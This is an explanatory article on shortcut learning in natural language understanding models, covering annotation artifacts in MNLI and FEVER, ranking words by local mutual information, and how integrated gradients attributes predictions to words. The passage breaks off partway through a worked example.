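# Integrated gradients, word frequency and shortcut learning in language understanding models

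## Language understanding tasks, datasets and lexical shortcuts

Natural language understanding (NLU) tasks require a model to classify a text, or answer a question about it, based on its meaning. Many of these tasks concern the relation between two texts. Models trained on them often reach high accuracy by relying on a few words in one of the texts, which predict the answer so well that the models hardly need the rest. Researchers call this shortcut learning. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) proposed to explain it through word statistics. They used integrated gradients, an attribution method, to find the words that contributed most to a model's predictions, and compared them with the words most closely associated with each answer in the training data. They tested BERT-base and DistilBERT, a compressed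 version of BERT. Both are tiny by 2026 standards, and the measurements describe that generation of models.

### Two tasks and their datasets

In natural language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), whose premises are image captions. The premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock" and contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The hypothesis that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family is neutral, because the caption doesn't give her reason for selling them.

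Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, built a broader successor, the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI). It holds about 433,000 pairs, 392,702 of them for training, and covers ten genres of American English, from telephone conversations to travel guides. The premises come from existing text. For each premise, a crowd worker wrote three hypotheses: one that was definitely correct, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Workers therefore wrote each hypothesis to fit a label set in advance. For the development and test pairs, four more workers chose labels independently, and the majority label matched the writer's intended label for 92.6% of these pairs.

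Fact verification is structured the same way. A model receives a claim and some evidence, and decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or does not settle it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island", which refutes the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai. The paper introduced a dataset of the same name, with 185,445 claims and evidence from Wikipedia. Trained annotators wrote the claims by extracting a fact from a Wikipedia sentence and then paraphrasing it, negating it, swapping one entity for another, or making it more general or more specific. The claims were labelled in a separate stage. The training split has 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted ones and 35,639 without enough information. Du and colleagues report 242,911 training instances for FEVER, compared with 145,449 claims in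 this split, presumably because a claim with several pieces of evidence yields several claim-evidence pairs.

In both datasets, then, one half of each pair is found text and the other half is text that somebody wrote to order.

### Fine-tuning an encoder

BERT is an encoder, a network that turns each word or word fragment into a vector that depends on the words around it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes two stages of training. The first, pre-training, uses about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and Wikipedia. The procedure selects 15% of the fragments, hides most of them, and trains the network to predict the originals from the context on both sides. It also trains the network to tell whether one passage followed another in the source text.

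Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained parameters and adapts them to a labelled task. For NLI, the two sentences form a single sequence, with a classification marker in front and a separator between them. The encoder's final vector for the classification marker, C, represents the whole pair and has 768 entries in BERT-base. A new output layer W, with one row for each label, converts C into probabilities p = softmax(CWᵀ). Training then adjusts W and all roughly 110 million pre-trained parameters to lower the loss, −log p(correct label), averaged over the training pairs. With three passes over the data, BERT-base reached 84.6% accuracy on MNLI test pairs from the same genres as the training set.

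That loss does not require the model to understand meaning or even to use both sentences. The model can rely on any input feature that lowers it. Du and colleagues kept this objective but replaced the simple output layer with a bidirectional recurrent network, which made the attribution analysis easier. They also held the encoder fixed for the first of six training passes.

### What counts as a shortcut

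*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that fits the training data and succeeds on new examples drawn in the same way (in-distribution data), but fails on data that differ systematically from the training set (out-of-distribution, or OOD, data). The intended rule works on both in-distribution and OOD data.

They illustrate the definition with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network scored well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by location. A rule based on shape or on the number of white pixels would have scored just as well on the original layout, so no in-distribution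 test could have shown which rule the network had learned.

Any rule fails on some distribution, even if only a contrived one, so calling a rule a shortcut requires a judgement about which changes in the data it should keep working under. That judgement depends on what the task was meant to be. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the people who set the problem determine the intended solution.

Shortcuts in language tasks come in several kinds. A survey by Du, He and colleagues (2022), *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, distinguishes four:

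- A lexical shortcut rests on the presence of particular words, as when a model predicts contradiction for any hypothesis that contains "never".
- An overlap shortcut counts the words that two texts share. By that rule "The doctor was paid by the actor" would entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- A position shortcut exploits where answers tend to sit, for example always in the same sentence of a passage.
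- A style shortcut responds to the manner of writing, whatever the content.

The 2021 study examines lexical shortcuts. Its method suits them because it gives each word its own score. A shortcut based on single words should affect those scores, but they may well miss overlap, which is a relation between two parts of the input.

### The case of "not"

Some words are legitimate evidence for a label, but it is difficult to say which. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in a real test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label, so p(label | word) should be uniform for every word. On this view, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. This applies even to "amazing" in a film review, because negation or sarcasm can reverse it and a competent reader would not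 judge by that word alone.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that almost nothing meets the criterion. In his miniature grammar of restaurant reviews, words become uninformative only if negated and plain statements are exactly balanced within both positive and negative reviews, which will hardly ever happen in real text. The criterion also doesn't distinguish words that affect the label from words that only correlate with it. If both "pizza" and "amazing" are associated with positive reviews, replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes it. Eisenstein would focus on words like "pizza". Finding them requires knowledge of the task, since both kinds of word can have the same statistics.

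"Not" does not fit clearly into either group. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two quantities that help describe such words. A word's probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another word that fits the context replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to an example that has neither the word nor the label would produce that label. An irrelevant word, such as a director's name in a film review, scores low on both.

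The premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" contradicts the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Removing "not" removes the contradiction, so the word is necessary in this example. It is not sufficient for a contradiction, since "The shop closed for good in May" entails "The shop was not open in June". It is also not always necessary. A premise saying that a woman was happy conflicts with a hypothesis in which she angrily remarks that something will not work, but the conflict comes from "angrily".

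A model should therefore use "not", but it goes wrong when it ignores what the word combines with. According to Joshi and colleagues, this can happen because the training data exaggerate the link between the word and the label, or because the model never learned how negation interacts with the rest of the sentence. A high attribution score on "not" cannot by itself distinguish this shortcut from understanding, because a model that handled negation perfectly should also give the word a high score in the example about the differential. Bihani and Rayz (2024) observe in their survey, *Learning Shortcuts*, that most work does not separate spurious words from genuine ones.

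### How annotation artifacts arise, and why a random split hides them

Training data exaggerate such links largely because of how people write when asked for a particular kind of sentence. Gururangan and colleagues call the resulting patterns annotation artifacts. A crowd worker who has to write a false sentence quickly can negate the premise, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became strong signs of contradiction. Workers can write a neutral sentence by adding a purpose or a reason, and an entailed one by using a vaguer noun. The SNLI instructions probably contributed, since their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and both words became markers of entailment.

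To measure the effect, Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on single words and word pairs from the hypothesis alone. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI correctly, compared with about 35% for always choosing the most common label. This can happen even if every example is labelled correctly, for instance because a disproportionate number of contradictions contain "not".

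Collecting more data in the same way does not remove this bias, as Gardner and colleagues show with a small model. Suppose a word is at first equally common under two labels, but whenever it appears with the second label, the writer discards the example with probability r and draws again. For every example that keeps the word with the first label, 1 − r examples keep it with the second, so the first label's share of examples with the word is 1/(2 − r). That share is one half when r = 0 and two thirds when r = 0.5. A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the biased share. A random split into training and test sets puts the same bias in both, so a rule that exploits the word also works on the test set.

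The habit persisted in FEVER despite efforts to prevent it. In trials, Thorne and colleagues noticed that most annotators struggled to negate a claim except by adding "not", so they redesigned the interface to highlight and discourage such alterations. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) reports that 83% of the occurrences of "did not" in the training set fell in refuted claims, although only about a fifth of the claims are refuted. The figure was 90% in the development set, and "failed to", "refused to" and "yet to" showed similar patterns. Shared writing habits can explain the match between the two sets, but shared source pages cannot, because Thorne and colleagues kept claims from any one Wikipedia page within a single split.

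The problem also arises when language models write the hypotheses, so the SNLI instructions themselves seem to encourage it. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave those instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, three language models from 2023. A BERT classifier that received only the generated hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the human-written originals. In Mistral's output, 94% of the hypotheses containing "not" were contradictions.

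### What a claim-only classifier can establish

Schuster and colleagues ran the corresponding test on FEVER by fine-tuning BERT on the claims without the evidence. BERT labelled 61.7% of the development claims correctly, whereas always choosing one label would give 33.3%. A leading system of the time that did receive evidence scored 69.7%.

World knowledge might explain part of this, since BERT was pre-trained on Wikipedia and could have learned there that some claims were false. To check, Schuster and colleagues trained an older sentence encoder on the claims twice. It scored 57.3% with pre-trained word vectors and 54.1% with random ones. Most of the advantage over 33.3% therefore does not depend on knowledge from pre-training, although the check does not show how much such knowledge helped BERT in particular.

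These results describe the datasets, and whether a model trained on full inputs uses the same shortcuts has to be tested on the model itself. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly. They kept each hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the right label changed. A model that judged by the hypothesis alone would get every rewritten pair wrong. RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, was trained on full pairs and got between 76% and 90% right for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the approach to more tasks and datasets and finds that full-input models may still rely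 on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

### The argument of Du and colleagues in three claims

That is what Du and colleagues set out to do, and their argument comes apart into three claims.

For each label, Du and colleagues rank the words of the training set by a score that rewards both frequency with the label and strength of association. A small group of words, the head, scores far above a long tail. They argue that models concentrate on the head and learn the tail poorly. They describe the head as mostly stop words, negations, numbers and punctuation with little bearing on the task. They could be right about where the attributions fall but wrong about how little these words matter, most obviously for "not", which can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

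Another is early learning, in which models pick up shortcut features within the first few iterations of training, because those features reduce the loss fastest, and learn from words in the tail later. This describes only the order of learning, so it could be true of a model that ends up using both kinds of word well.

The last is worse performance outside the training distribution. A model that relies on head words should lose accuracy on data where those words no longer predict the label. This drop is necessary for the claim but does not prove it, because a test set built to break one correlation may also be harder in other ways.

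## Ranking words by their association with a label

The claim that models concentrate on the top-ranked words depends on how the words are scored. Du and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI), which they took from Schuster and colleagues, who had used it to look for phrases in FEVER that give away the label. LMI is high for words that appear often with a label and predict it well, but a word can score highly mostly because it is common.

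### Local mutual information

The LMI of a word w and a label y is

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Schuster and colleagues estimated each term by counting. They worked with n-grams, which are sequences of n words, and in their notation |D| is the number of n-gram occurrences in the training set. For single words, |D| is the number of word occurrences, and the terms are:

- p(w, y) = count(w, y) / |D|, the share of all word occurrences that are occurrences of w in an example with label y.
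- p(y | w) = count(w, y) / count(w), the share of w's own occurrences that fall under y.
- p(y) = count(y) / |D|, the share of all word occurrences that fall under y.

The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the word and the label. It is zero if w occurs under y exactly as often as words in general do, positive if more often, and negative if less often. The factor p(w, y) weights the PMI by how often the word and label occur together. This weighting is useful because the LMI scores of all word-label pairs add up to the mutual information between words and labels, the standard measure of how much information one variable gives about another. Each score is therefore one pair's contribution to that total.

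Du and colleagues give the same formula but describe |D| as the number of unique words and count(w) as the total number of words in the training set. Neither description can be right as written. Their |D| would multiply every score by the same factor without changing the ranking. Their count(w) would be the same large number for every word, so nearly all scores would be negative and the most common words would rank lowest, the opposite of what they report. They presumably counted as Schuster and colleagues did.

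### Four words in an invented dataset

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 word occurrences, split equally among three labels. The table shows the scores of four words for the label "contradiction", calculated with natural logarithms.

| Word | Occurrences | Under contradiction | p(y given w) | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 200 | 120 | 0.60 | 0.0071 |
| never | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.0018 |
| the | 600 | 204 | 0.34 | 0.0004 |
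| vacant | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.0002 |

For "not", p(w, y) is 120/10,000, or 0.012. The ratio of 0.60 to one third is 1.8, whose logarithm is 0.588, so the score is 0.012 × 0.588, or 0.0071. "Never" predicts contradiction better but is a tenth as common, so its score is about a quarter as high. "The" barely predicts contradiction, at 34% compared with 33.3% for words in general, but it still outranks "vacant", which appears only in contradictions.

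Ranking by p(y | w) would move "vacant" from last place to first, followed by "never", "not" and "the". But "vacant" occurs only twice, which is very little evidence. If the labels were random, a word that occurred twice would fall under contradiction both times with probability 1/9. Schuster and colleagues preferred LMI because p(y | w) favours rare n-grams.

LMI has the opposite bias, toward frequent words. In this dataset a word's score cannot exceed count(w)/|D| times log 3, which it reaches when all its occurrences fall under one label. A word therefore needs at least 65 occurrences to match the score of "not", even if every one of them is in a contradiction. Frequency can also make up for a very weak association. If its share stayed at 34%, "the" would overtake "never" at about 2,660 occurrences.

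Each label has its own ranking, and the same word can rank fairly high for one label and near the bottom for another. A word that occurs more often than expected under one label must occur less often than expected under at least one other. For example, if the remaining 396 occurrences of "the" split evenly between entailment and neutral, its LMI for each would be about −0.0002.

### The top of the FEVER ranking

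These ten bigrams (two-word sequences) have the highest LMI for refuted claims in FEVER, according to Schuster and colleagues. The LMI values are in millionths.

| Bigram | LMI, training set | Share refuted, training set | Share refuted, development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 1478 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| yet to | 721 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| does not | 680 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| refused to | 638 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
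| failed to | 613 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| only ever | 526 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| incapable being | 511 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| to be | 438 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| unable to | 369 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| not have | 352 | 0.78 | 0.92 |

About 20% of the training claims are refuted, compared with a third of the development claims, so the two columns of shares have different baselines. All of the ten bigrams except "to be" are strong cues by either baseline. Half the occurrences of "to be" are in refuted claims, which is well above 20% but far below the 88% for "unable to". "To be" still ranks higher than "unable to", and the two scores imply that it is more than three times as common.

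The rankings for the other two labels look different. For supported claims, the top bigram is "united states", with a share of 64%, compared with the 55% of all training claims that are supported. For claims without enough information, the list includes "wyatt earp", "will ferrell" and "tim rice", none of which occurs in the development set. A high LMI can therefore reflect the topics that happened to appear in the training data as well as annotators' habits.

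How the text is prepared also affects the ranking. "Incapable being" and "from united", another bigram on the list for supported claims, suggest that Schuster and colleagues dropped articles and some prepositions before counting. That would help explain why phrases such as "in the" are missing.

### Head, tail and two other long tails

Du and colleagues ranked single words because they found that the models mostly focused on one shortcut word rather than a phrase. For each label, the top 5% of words form the head and the rest form the tail. They chose 5% because in their experience it captured most of the shortcut words.

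Their description of the head as mostly stop words, negations, numbers and punctuation can only be true of its upper end. Gardner and colleagues counted about 28,000 distinct words in SNLI, and 5% of that is 1,400. English has far fewer function words (articles, prepositions, conjunctions and other grammatical words). The list in *Non-Zipfian Distribution of Stopwords or Function Words and Subset Selection Models* (2026) has 228 entries, which already include negations such as "not", "no" and "nobody". Most of the 1,400 would therefore have to be other words, such as numerals and common nouns and verbs. MNLI covers ten genres, so its vocabulary is presumably larger.

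The long tail of LMI scores is easy to confuse with Zipf's law, which describes only word frequency. In most large collections of text, the frequency of the r-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/r, so a few words make up much of the text and most words are rare. LMI also depends on the labels, but much of the shape of its distribution comes from word frequency.

If the training labels were shuffled at random, every word would keep its frequency and every real association would disappear, but chance would still leave small surpluses. A word with n occurrences would typically have a surplus or deficit of about √(n · p(y) · (1 − p(y))) occurrences under a given label. When the association is weak, LMI is roughly that surplus or deficit divided by |D|. Chance scores therefore grow with the square root of a word's frequency, and common words that happened to have a surplus would fill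 the top of the shuffled ranking. In the invented dataset, a typical chance score for "the" would be about 0.0012 above or below zero, which is three times its actual score of 0.0004. For "vacant" it would be about 0.00007.

The head of the ranking consists of common words partly because of the measure, and meaningless labels would give much the same result. Du and colleagues report no comparison with shuffled labels. The same problem affects their later result on how often the most highly attributed word falls in the head, because common words appear in nearly every sentence.

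They attribute the long tail mainly to the annotation process and expect it to be weaker in datasets where crowd workers did not write the inputs. In support, they report that a FEVER classifier reached 67.2% accuracy with the claim alone, 28.6% with the evidence alone and 85.1% with both. This confirms that the claims contain clues to the label, but it doesn't show that these clues produce the long tail.

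A dataset built differently suggests that phrases with high LMI need not be strong predictors of a label. For *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) started from yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine, and annotators only turned them into statements. The bigrams "the same", "is the", "is a" and "there is" still had high LMI, and together they appear in about a quarter of the questions. The researchers attributed these scores to frequency, since the answers to questions containing the bigrams were quite mixed. Bigrams more strongly associated with one answer, such as "has never", accounted for less than 2% of the dataset.

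The long tail that Du and colleagues describe consists of words. In machine learning, "long-tailed" more often describes a dataset in which a few classes have most of the examples and many classes have very few. MNLI does not have that imbalance, since its three labels appear in nearly equal numbers.

### Other ways to weigh frequency

Three other scores use the same counts but give frequency less weight, and one of them, pointwise mutual information (PMI), gives it none. For a fixed label, PMI ranks words in the same order as p(y | w), the probability of the label given the word. Without a frequency cutoff, a word that occurs only once, in an example with that label, would therefore rank at the top. Gardner and colleagues note that earlier studies avoided this with arbitrary cutoffs.

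Their own alternative is a significance test. If w has n occurrences, a share p̂ of them under the label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word carried no information, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √( p₀(1 − p₀) / n )

The result, z, is the number of standard errors between the observed share and the expected share, p₀, which is one third for SNLI. The significance level of 0.01 is divided by the 28,000 words under test, because testing so many words would otherwise produce many false positives. This puts the threshold at a z of about 5.

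Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, keeps the form of LMI but replaces the joint probability with the logarithm of the joint count:

LF-LMI(w, y) = log(count(w, y)) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

Here are all four scores for the words in the invented dataset.

| Word | PMI | Log-frequency LMI | z | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
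| not | 0.59 | 2.81 | 8.0 | 0.0071 |
| never | 0.99 | 2.87 | 5.4 | 0.0018 |
| the | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.3 | 0.0004 |
| vacant | 1.10 | 0.76 | 2.0 | 0.0002 |

Of the four measures, only LMI ranks "the" above "vacant". LMI also depends most on word frequency. For a fixed p(y | w), LMI grows in proportion to the number of times the word occurs, z grows with the square root of that number, log-frequency LMI grows with its logarithm, and PMI does not change.

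Román Jaimes ranked the SNLI bigrams for contradiction by both versions of LMI, and the two top-fifteen lists have only six bigrams in common. Standard LMI put "in the" first, although only 42% of that bigram's occurrences are in contradictions, and five of the top fifteen have a share below one half. Log-frequency LMI put "nobody is" first, with a share of 100%, and none of its top fifteen has a share below 83%. Its list also includes four negations that are absent from the standard list: "no one", "are no", "nobody has" and "is no".

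The phrase "in the" carries some information about the label, although Román Jaimes treats it as noise. It occurs 33,127 times, and 42% of those occurrences are in contradictions, about 2,900 more than an even split would give. The corresponding surplus for "nobody is" is about 1,200. Some of the surplus for "in the" may come from neighbouring words, since "sleeping in" and "swimming in" are also strong cues, and no score of this kind can separate the effect of a word from that of the words it usually appears with.

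A rule that predicts contradiction whenever "in the" appears would be wrong more often than right, so log-frequency LMI is better for finding cues that predict a label on their own. LMI is better for measuring a word's total effect across the dataset, which is also close to what drives the first step of training.

Weak associations can influence models too. The z-statistic ranks many common words highly even though they lean only slightly towards one label. In SNLI, "for" and "to" rank highest for neutral, and "there" ranks highest for entailment. To test whether models had learned such associations, Gardner and colleagues gave them single-word inputs. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. In a model trained on SNLI, the label's average probability was higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment,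 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In a model trained on RTE, an entailment dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. Gardner and colleagues caution that one-word inputs are unnatural, so a model may treat the same words differently inside a sentence.

A model does not necessarily use a strong association in the data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, tested ten patterns that correlate with labels in MNLI. They rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same, and checked whether the model's prediction shifted. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. Neither model relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although it multiplies the odds of contradiction by about ten, compared with 2.86 for "never" alone.

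### Which correlations count as spurious

Even a perfect measure of association would not show whether the association is legitimate. Gardner and colleagues count every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, because context can reverse what the word implies. They accept that exploiting a word like "amazing" is useful for classifying real film reviews accurately, but they object when a model can use the same shortcut to score well on a dataset meant to measure understanding.

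Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. They construct a training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each of the four words appears once under each label, so no single word gives any information about the label. A model can still memorise the pairs, and if it learns that "very good" is positive, it will misjudge "not very good". By the logic of Gardner and colleagues, pairs should then be uninformative too, and after them triples. Once every combination up to the length of the longest text is uninformative, a model can learn nothing from the dataset.

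Gardner and colleagues concede that what counts as a simple feature is somewhat arbitrary. Using only single words can still be sensible in practice, since they are the easiest cues to exploit. But the arbitrariness weakens the claim that the distinction between single words and combinations follows from the nature of language.

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that perfect balance is desirable. Readers rely on default assumptions because most texts leave much of their context unstated. For example, someone who receives a gift is probably happy, though in some stories they aren't. A model without these defaults would understand less. The two sides are partly addressing different questions, since a correlation can be worth learning even if it is a poor thing to test.

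In Eisenstein's miniature grammar, the sentiment of a review depends on a verb phrase, such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective, such as "delicious" or "disappointing". Changing either can flip the sentiment, and either can correlate with it. Researchers tend to be suspicious of the correlation with the negation "wasn't" and comfortable with the correlation with "delicious", but neither the statistics nor the causal structure of the example justifies the difference. Eisenstein suggests that one might justify it by looking across many tasks and preferring each word to be informative about only a few labels.

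According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), a spurious correlation between text and label requires a third factor that is informative about both. The survey gives negation in NLI as an example, because negation words go with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people write under more natural conditions. The LMI of "not" combines two effects that Joshi and colleagues describe. Negation affects whether two sentences contradict each other, and annotators' habits strengthen the correlation.

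Ravuru and Srivastava take a different view of negation, which they consider logically independent of the answer in NLI. That is hard to accept, because many contradictions depend on a "not". They also ran their rewriting test on sentiment classifiers, where strongly predictive words are easy to find, and it flagged none of the 13 words they could test. Their explanation is that sentiment words, unlike negation, correlate with the label because they are what the task measures. The sentiment result is weaker than it looks, because a rewrite that preserves the sentiment must express it in other words, which the model can also use.

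### Whether head words matter to the task

Du and colleagues assume that words in the head carry little information for the task, by which they mean that these words have little to do with the meaning the model is supposed to judge. The assumption is plainly false if it refers to information about the label, since a high LMI means that a word contributes a lot of it. They argue that MNLI and FEVER cover many topics, so the words that matter most in one example will rarely appear in others and will end up in the tail. This is a good reason to expect important words in the tail, but it doesn't show that the words in the head are unimportant, because a word can be both common and decisive.

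An example from Du and colleagues illustrates the gap. The premise mentions increasing national saving to 19, and the hypothesis states that national savings are 18 now. The correct label is contradiction, but the model predicted entailment, and they attribute the error to the "shortcut number 18". A reader would surely need that number to reach the right answer, so the model's mistake was using it incorrectly.

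Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) ran a broader test in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, deleting whole classes of words from MNLI and measuring the effect on BERT-base, which scored 83.74% on the intact development set. They deleted the words either from the test examples alone or from the training examples as well, so that the model could adapt. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

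| Deleted words | Test examples only | Training and test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Pronouns | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| Numerals | 2.03 | 1.87 |
| Determiners | 4.44 | 2.42 |
| Adjectives | 9.13 | 7.30 |
| Verbs | 9.78 | 7.44 |
| Adverbs | 11.33 | 8.05 |
| Nouns | 13.94 | 10.35 |

The first four rows support Du and colleagues, at least when each word class is considered separately, but the losses add up. When Talman and colleagues kept only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in both training and testing, accuracy fell by 7.45 points, about as much as when they removed only verbs.

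Deleting the adverbs reduced performance nearly as much as deleting the nouns, even though the data contain 4.5 times as many nouns as adverbs. Standard part-of-speech taggers class "not" and "never" as adverbs, so negation could well account for much of the loss. This experiment cannot show whether the model lost a shortcut or a piece of meaning, because deleting "not" removes both.

Joshi and colleagues found that removing information about negation from the model's internal representations significantly hurt performance. This kind of removal is effective for irrelevant features.

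Some less conspicuous function words matter as well. *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (2019) uses MNLI pairs in which changing one function word in the premise changes the correct label. Its test cases include quantifiers such as "all" and "some", number words, and words for spatial relations. Even conjunctions can differ in their effects. In *Stop Removing Stopwords* (2026), a study of court opinions, deleting "and" improved a text model by a tiny amount and deleting "or" harmed it by almost exactly the same amount, although the two words are equally frequent there.

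All these experiments except the probing study measure the effect on a model. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) instead uses a criterion based only on the task, where a negation is important if removing it changes the correct label. In the earlier example about the differential, "not" meets this criterion and "the" would not, but a ranking by LMI can place both in the head.

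## How integrated gradients scores the words of a sentence

A ranking by LMI describes the training data but cannot show which words a model uses. To identify those words, Du and colleagues used integrated gradients (IG), the attribution method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). IG compares the actual input with a baseline that should carry no information, and divides the difference between the model's two outputs among the parts of the input.

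### Gradients and saturation

A neural network receives each word as a vector of numbers called an embedding. The gradient of the output with respect to one of these numbers is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly. In a linear model such as F = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient for x₁ is always w₁, and multiplying it by x₁ gives exactly what x₁ adds to the output. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the input, so it only describes the effect of a very small change.

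The gradient can be misleading once the output has levelled off, or saturated. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Suppose x is the number of negations in a hypothesis and f is a model's score for contradiction. With two negations the gradient is zero, because a slightly higher or lower x would give the same score. But the score depends entirely on the negations, since it would be 0 without them.

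Probabilities saturate too. With two labels, the gradient of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit, the raw score behind it. This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99, so a confident model has tiny gradients for every word. The factor is the same for every word in a sentence, so it doesn't change their order. Saturation inside the network is more harmful because it can shrink the gradient for some words and not others.

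### Averaging gradients along a path

IG avoids the problem by averaging the gradient over many inputs. These inputs lie on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x. For the i-th number in the input,

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the negation example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 between the input and the baseline gives 1, which is the whole change in the score.

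The two negations can also be separate inputs, a and b, with the score min(1, a + b). IG then gives each 0.5. A test that deleted one word at a time would give each 0, since either negation is enough to keep the score at 1.

A computer approximates the integral by a sum over m steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · (1/m) · Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

With one step (m = 1), the sum is the gradient at the actual input times the input's difference from the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum to within 5% of the integral, although a highly nonlinear translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

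### The axioms

It is hard to test an attribution method by experiment. If removing the highest-scoring pixels of an image lowers a network's confidence, the pixels may have mattered, or the network may simply never have seen an image with holes in it. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore started from conditions, or axioms, that any good method should satisfy:

- Completeness requires the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline. IG satisfies this by the fundamental theorem of calculus. It also provides a practical check, because a sum that is far from the difference means that m is too small.
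- Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature must receive a non-zero score. A feature that never affects the output must receive zero. Plain gradients fail the first part, as in the negation example.
- Implementation invariance requires equal scores for two networks that give the same output for every input, however differently they compute it. Two rival methods, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, fail here because their rules for passing scores back through a network depend on its internal structure.

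Methods that use other paths from the baseline to the input also satisfy these axioms. The straight line, which IG uses, is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with the same role and the same values. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, averages over several paths instead. It switches the features one at a time from their baseline value to their actual value and averages the results over every possible order. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley–Shubik gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between these answers is somewhat subjective.

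### A worked example

Let F(a, b) = 0.2a + 0.6ab, where a and b each represent a word and equal 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. The first word adds 0.2 by itself. The second has an effect only when the first is present, just as "not" has an effect only when there is something to negate. F rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 0.8 at the input (1, 1).

The plain gradients are ∂F/∂a = 0.2 + 0.6b and ∂F/∂b = 0.6a. At the input they equal 0.8 and 0.6. They add up to 1.4 because each includes the full 0.6 from the combination of a and b.

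On the straight path, a and b both equal α, and the differences from the baseline are both 1. The IG scores are therefore

IG for a = ∫₀¹ (0.2 + 0.6α) dα = 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5

IG for b = ∫₀¹ 0.6α dα = 0.3

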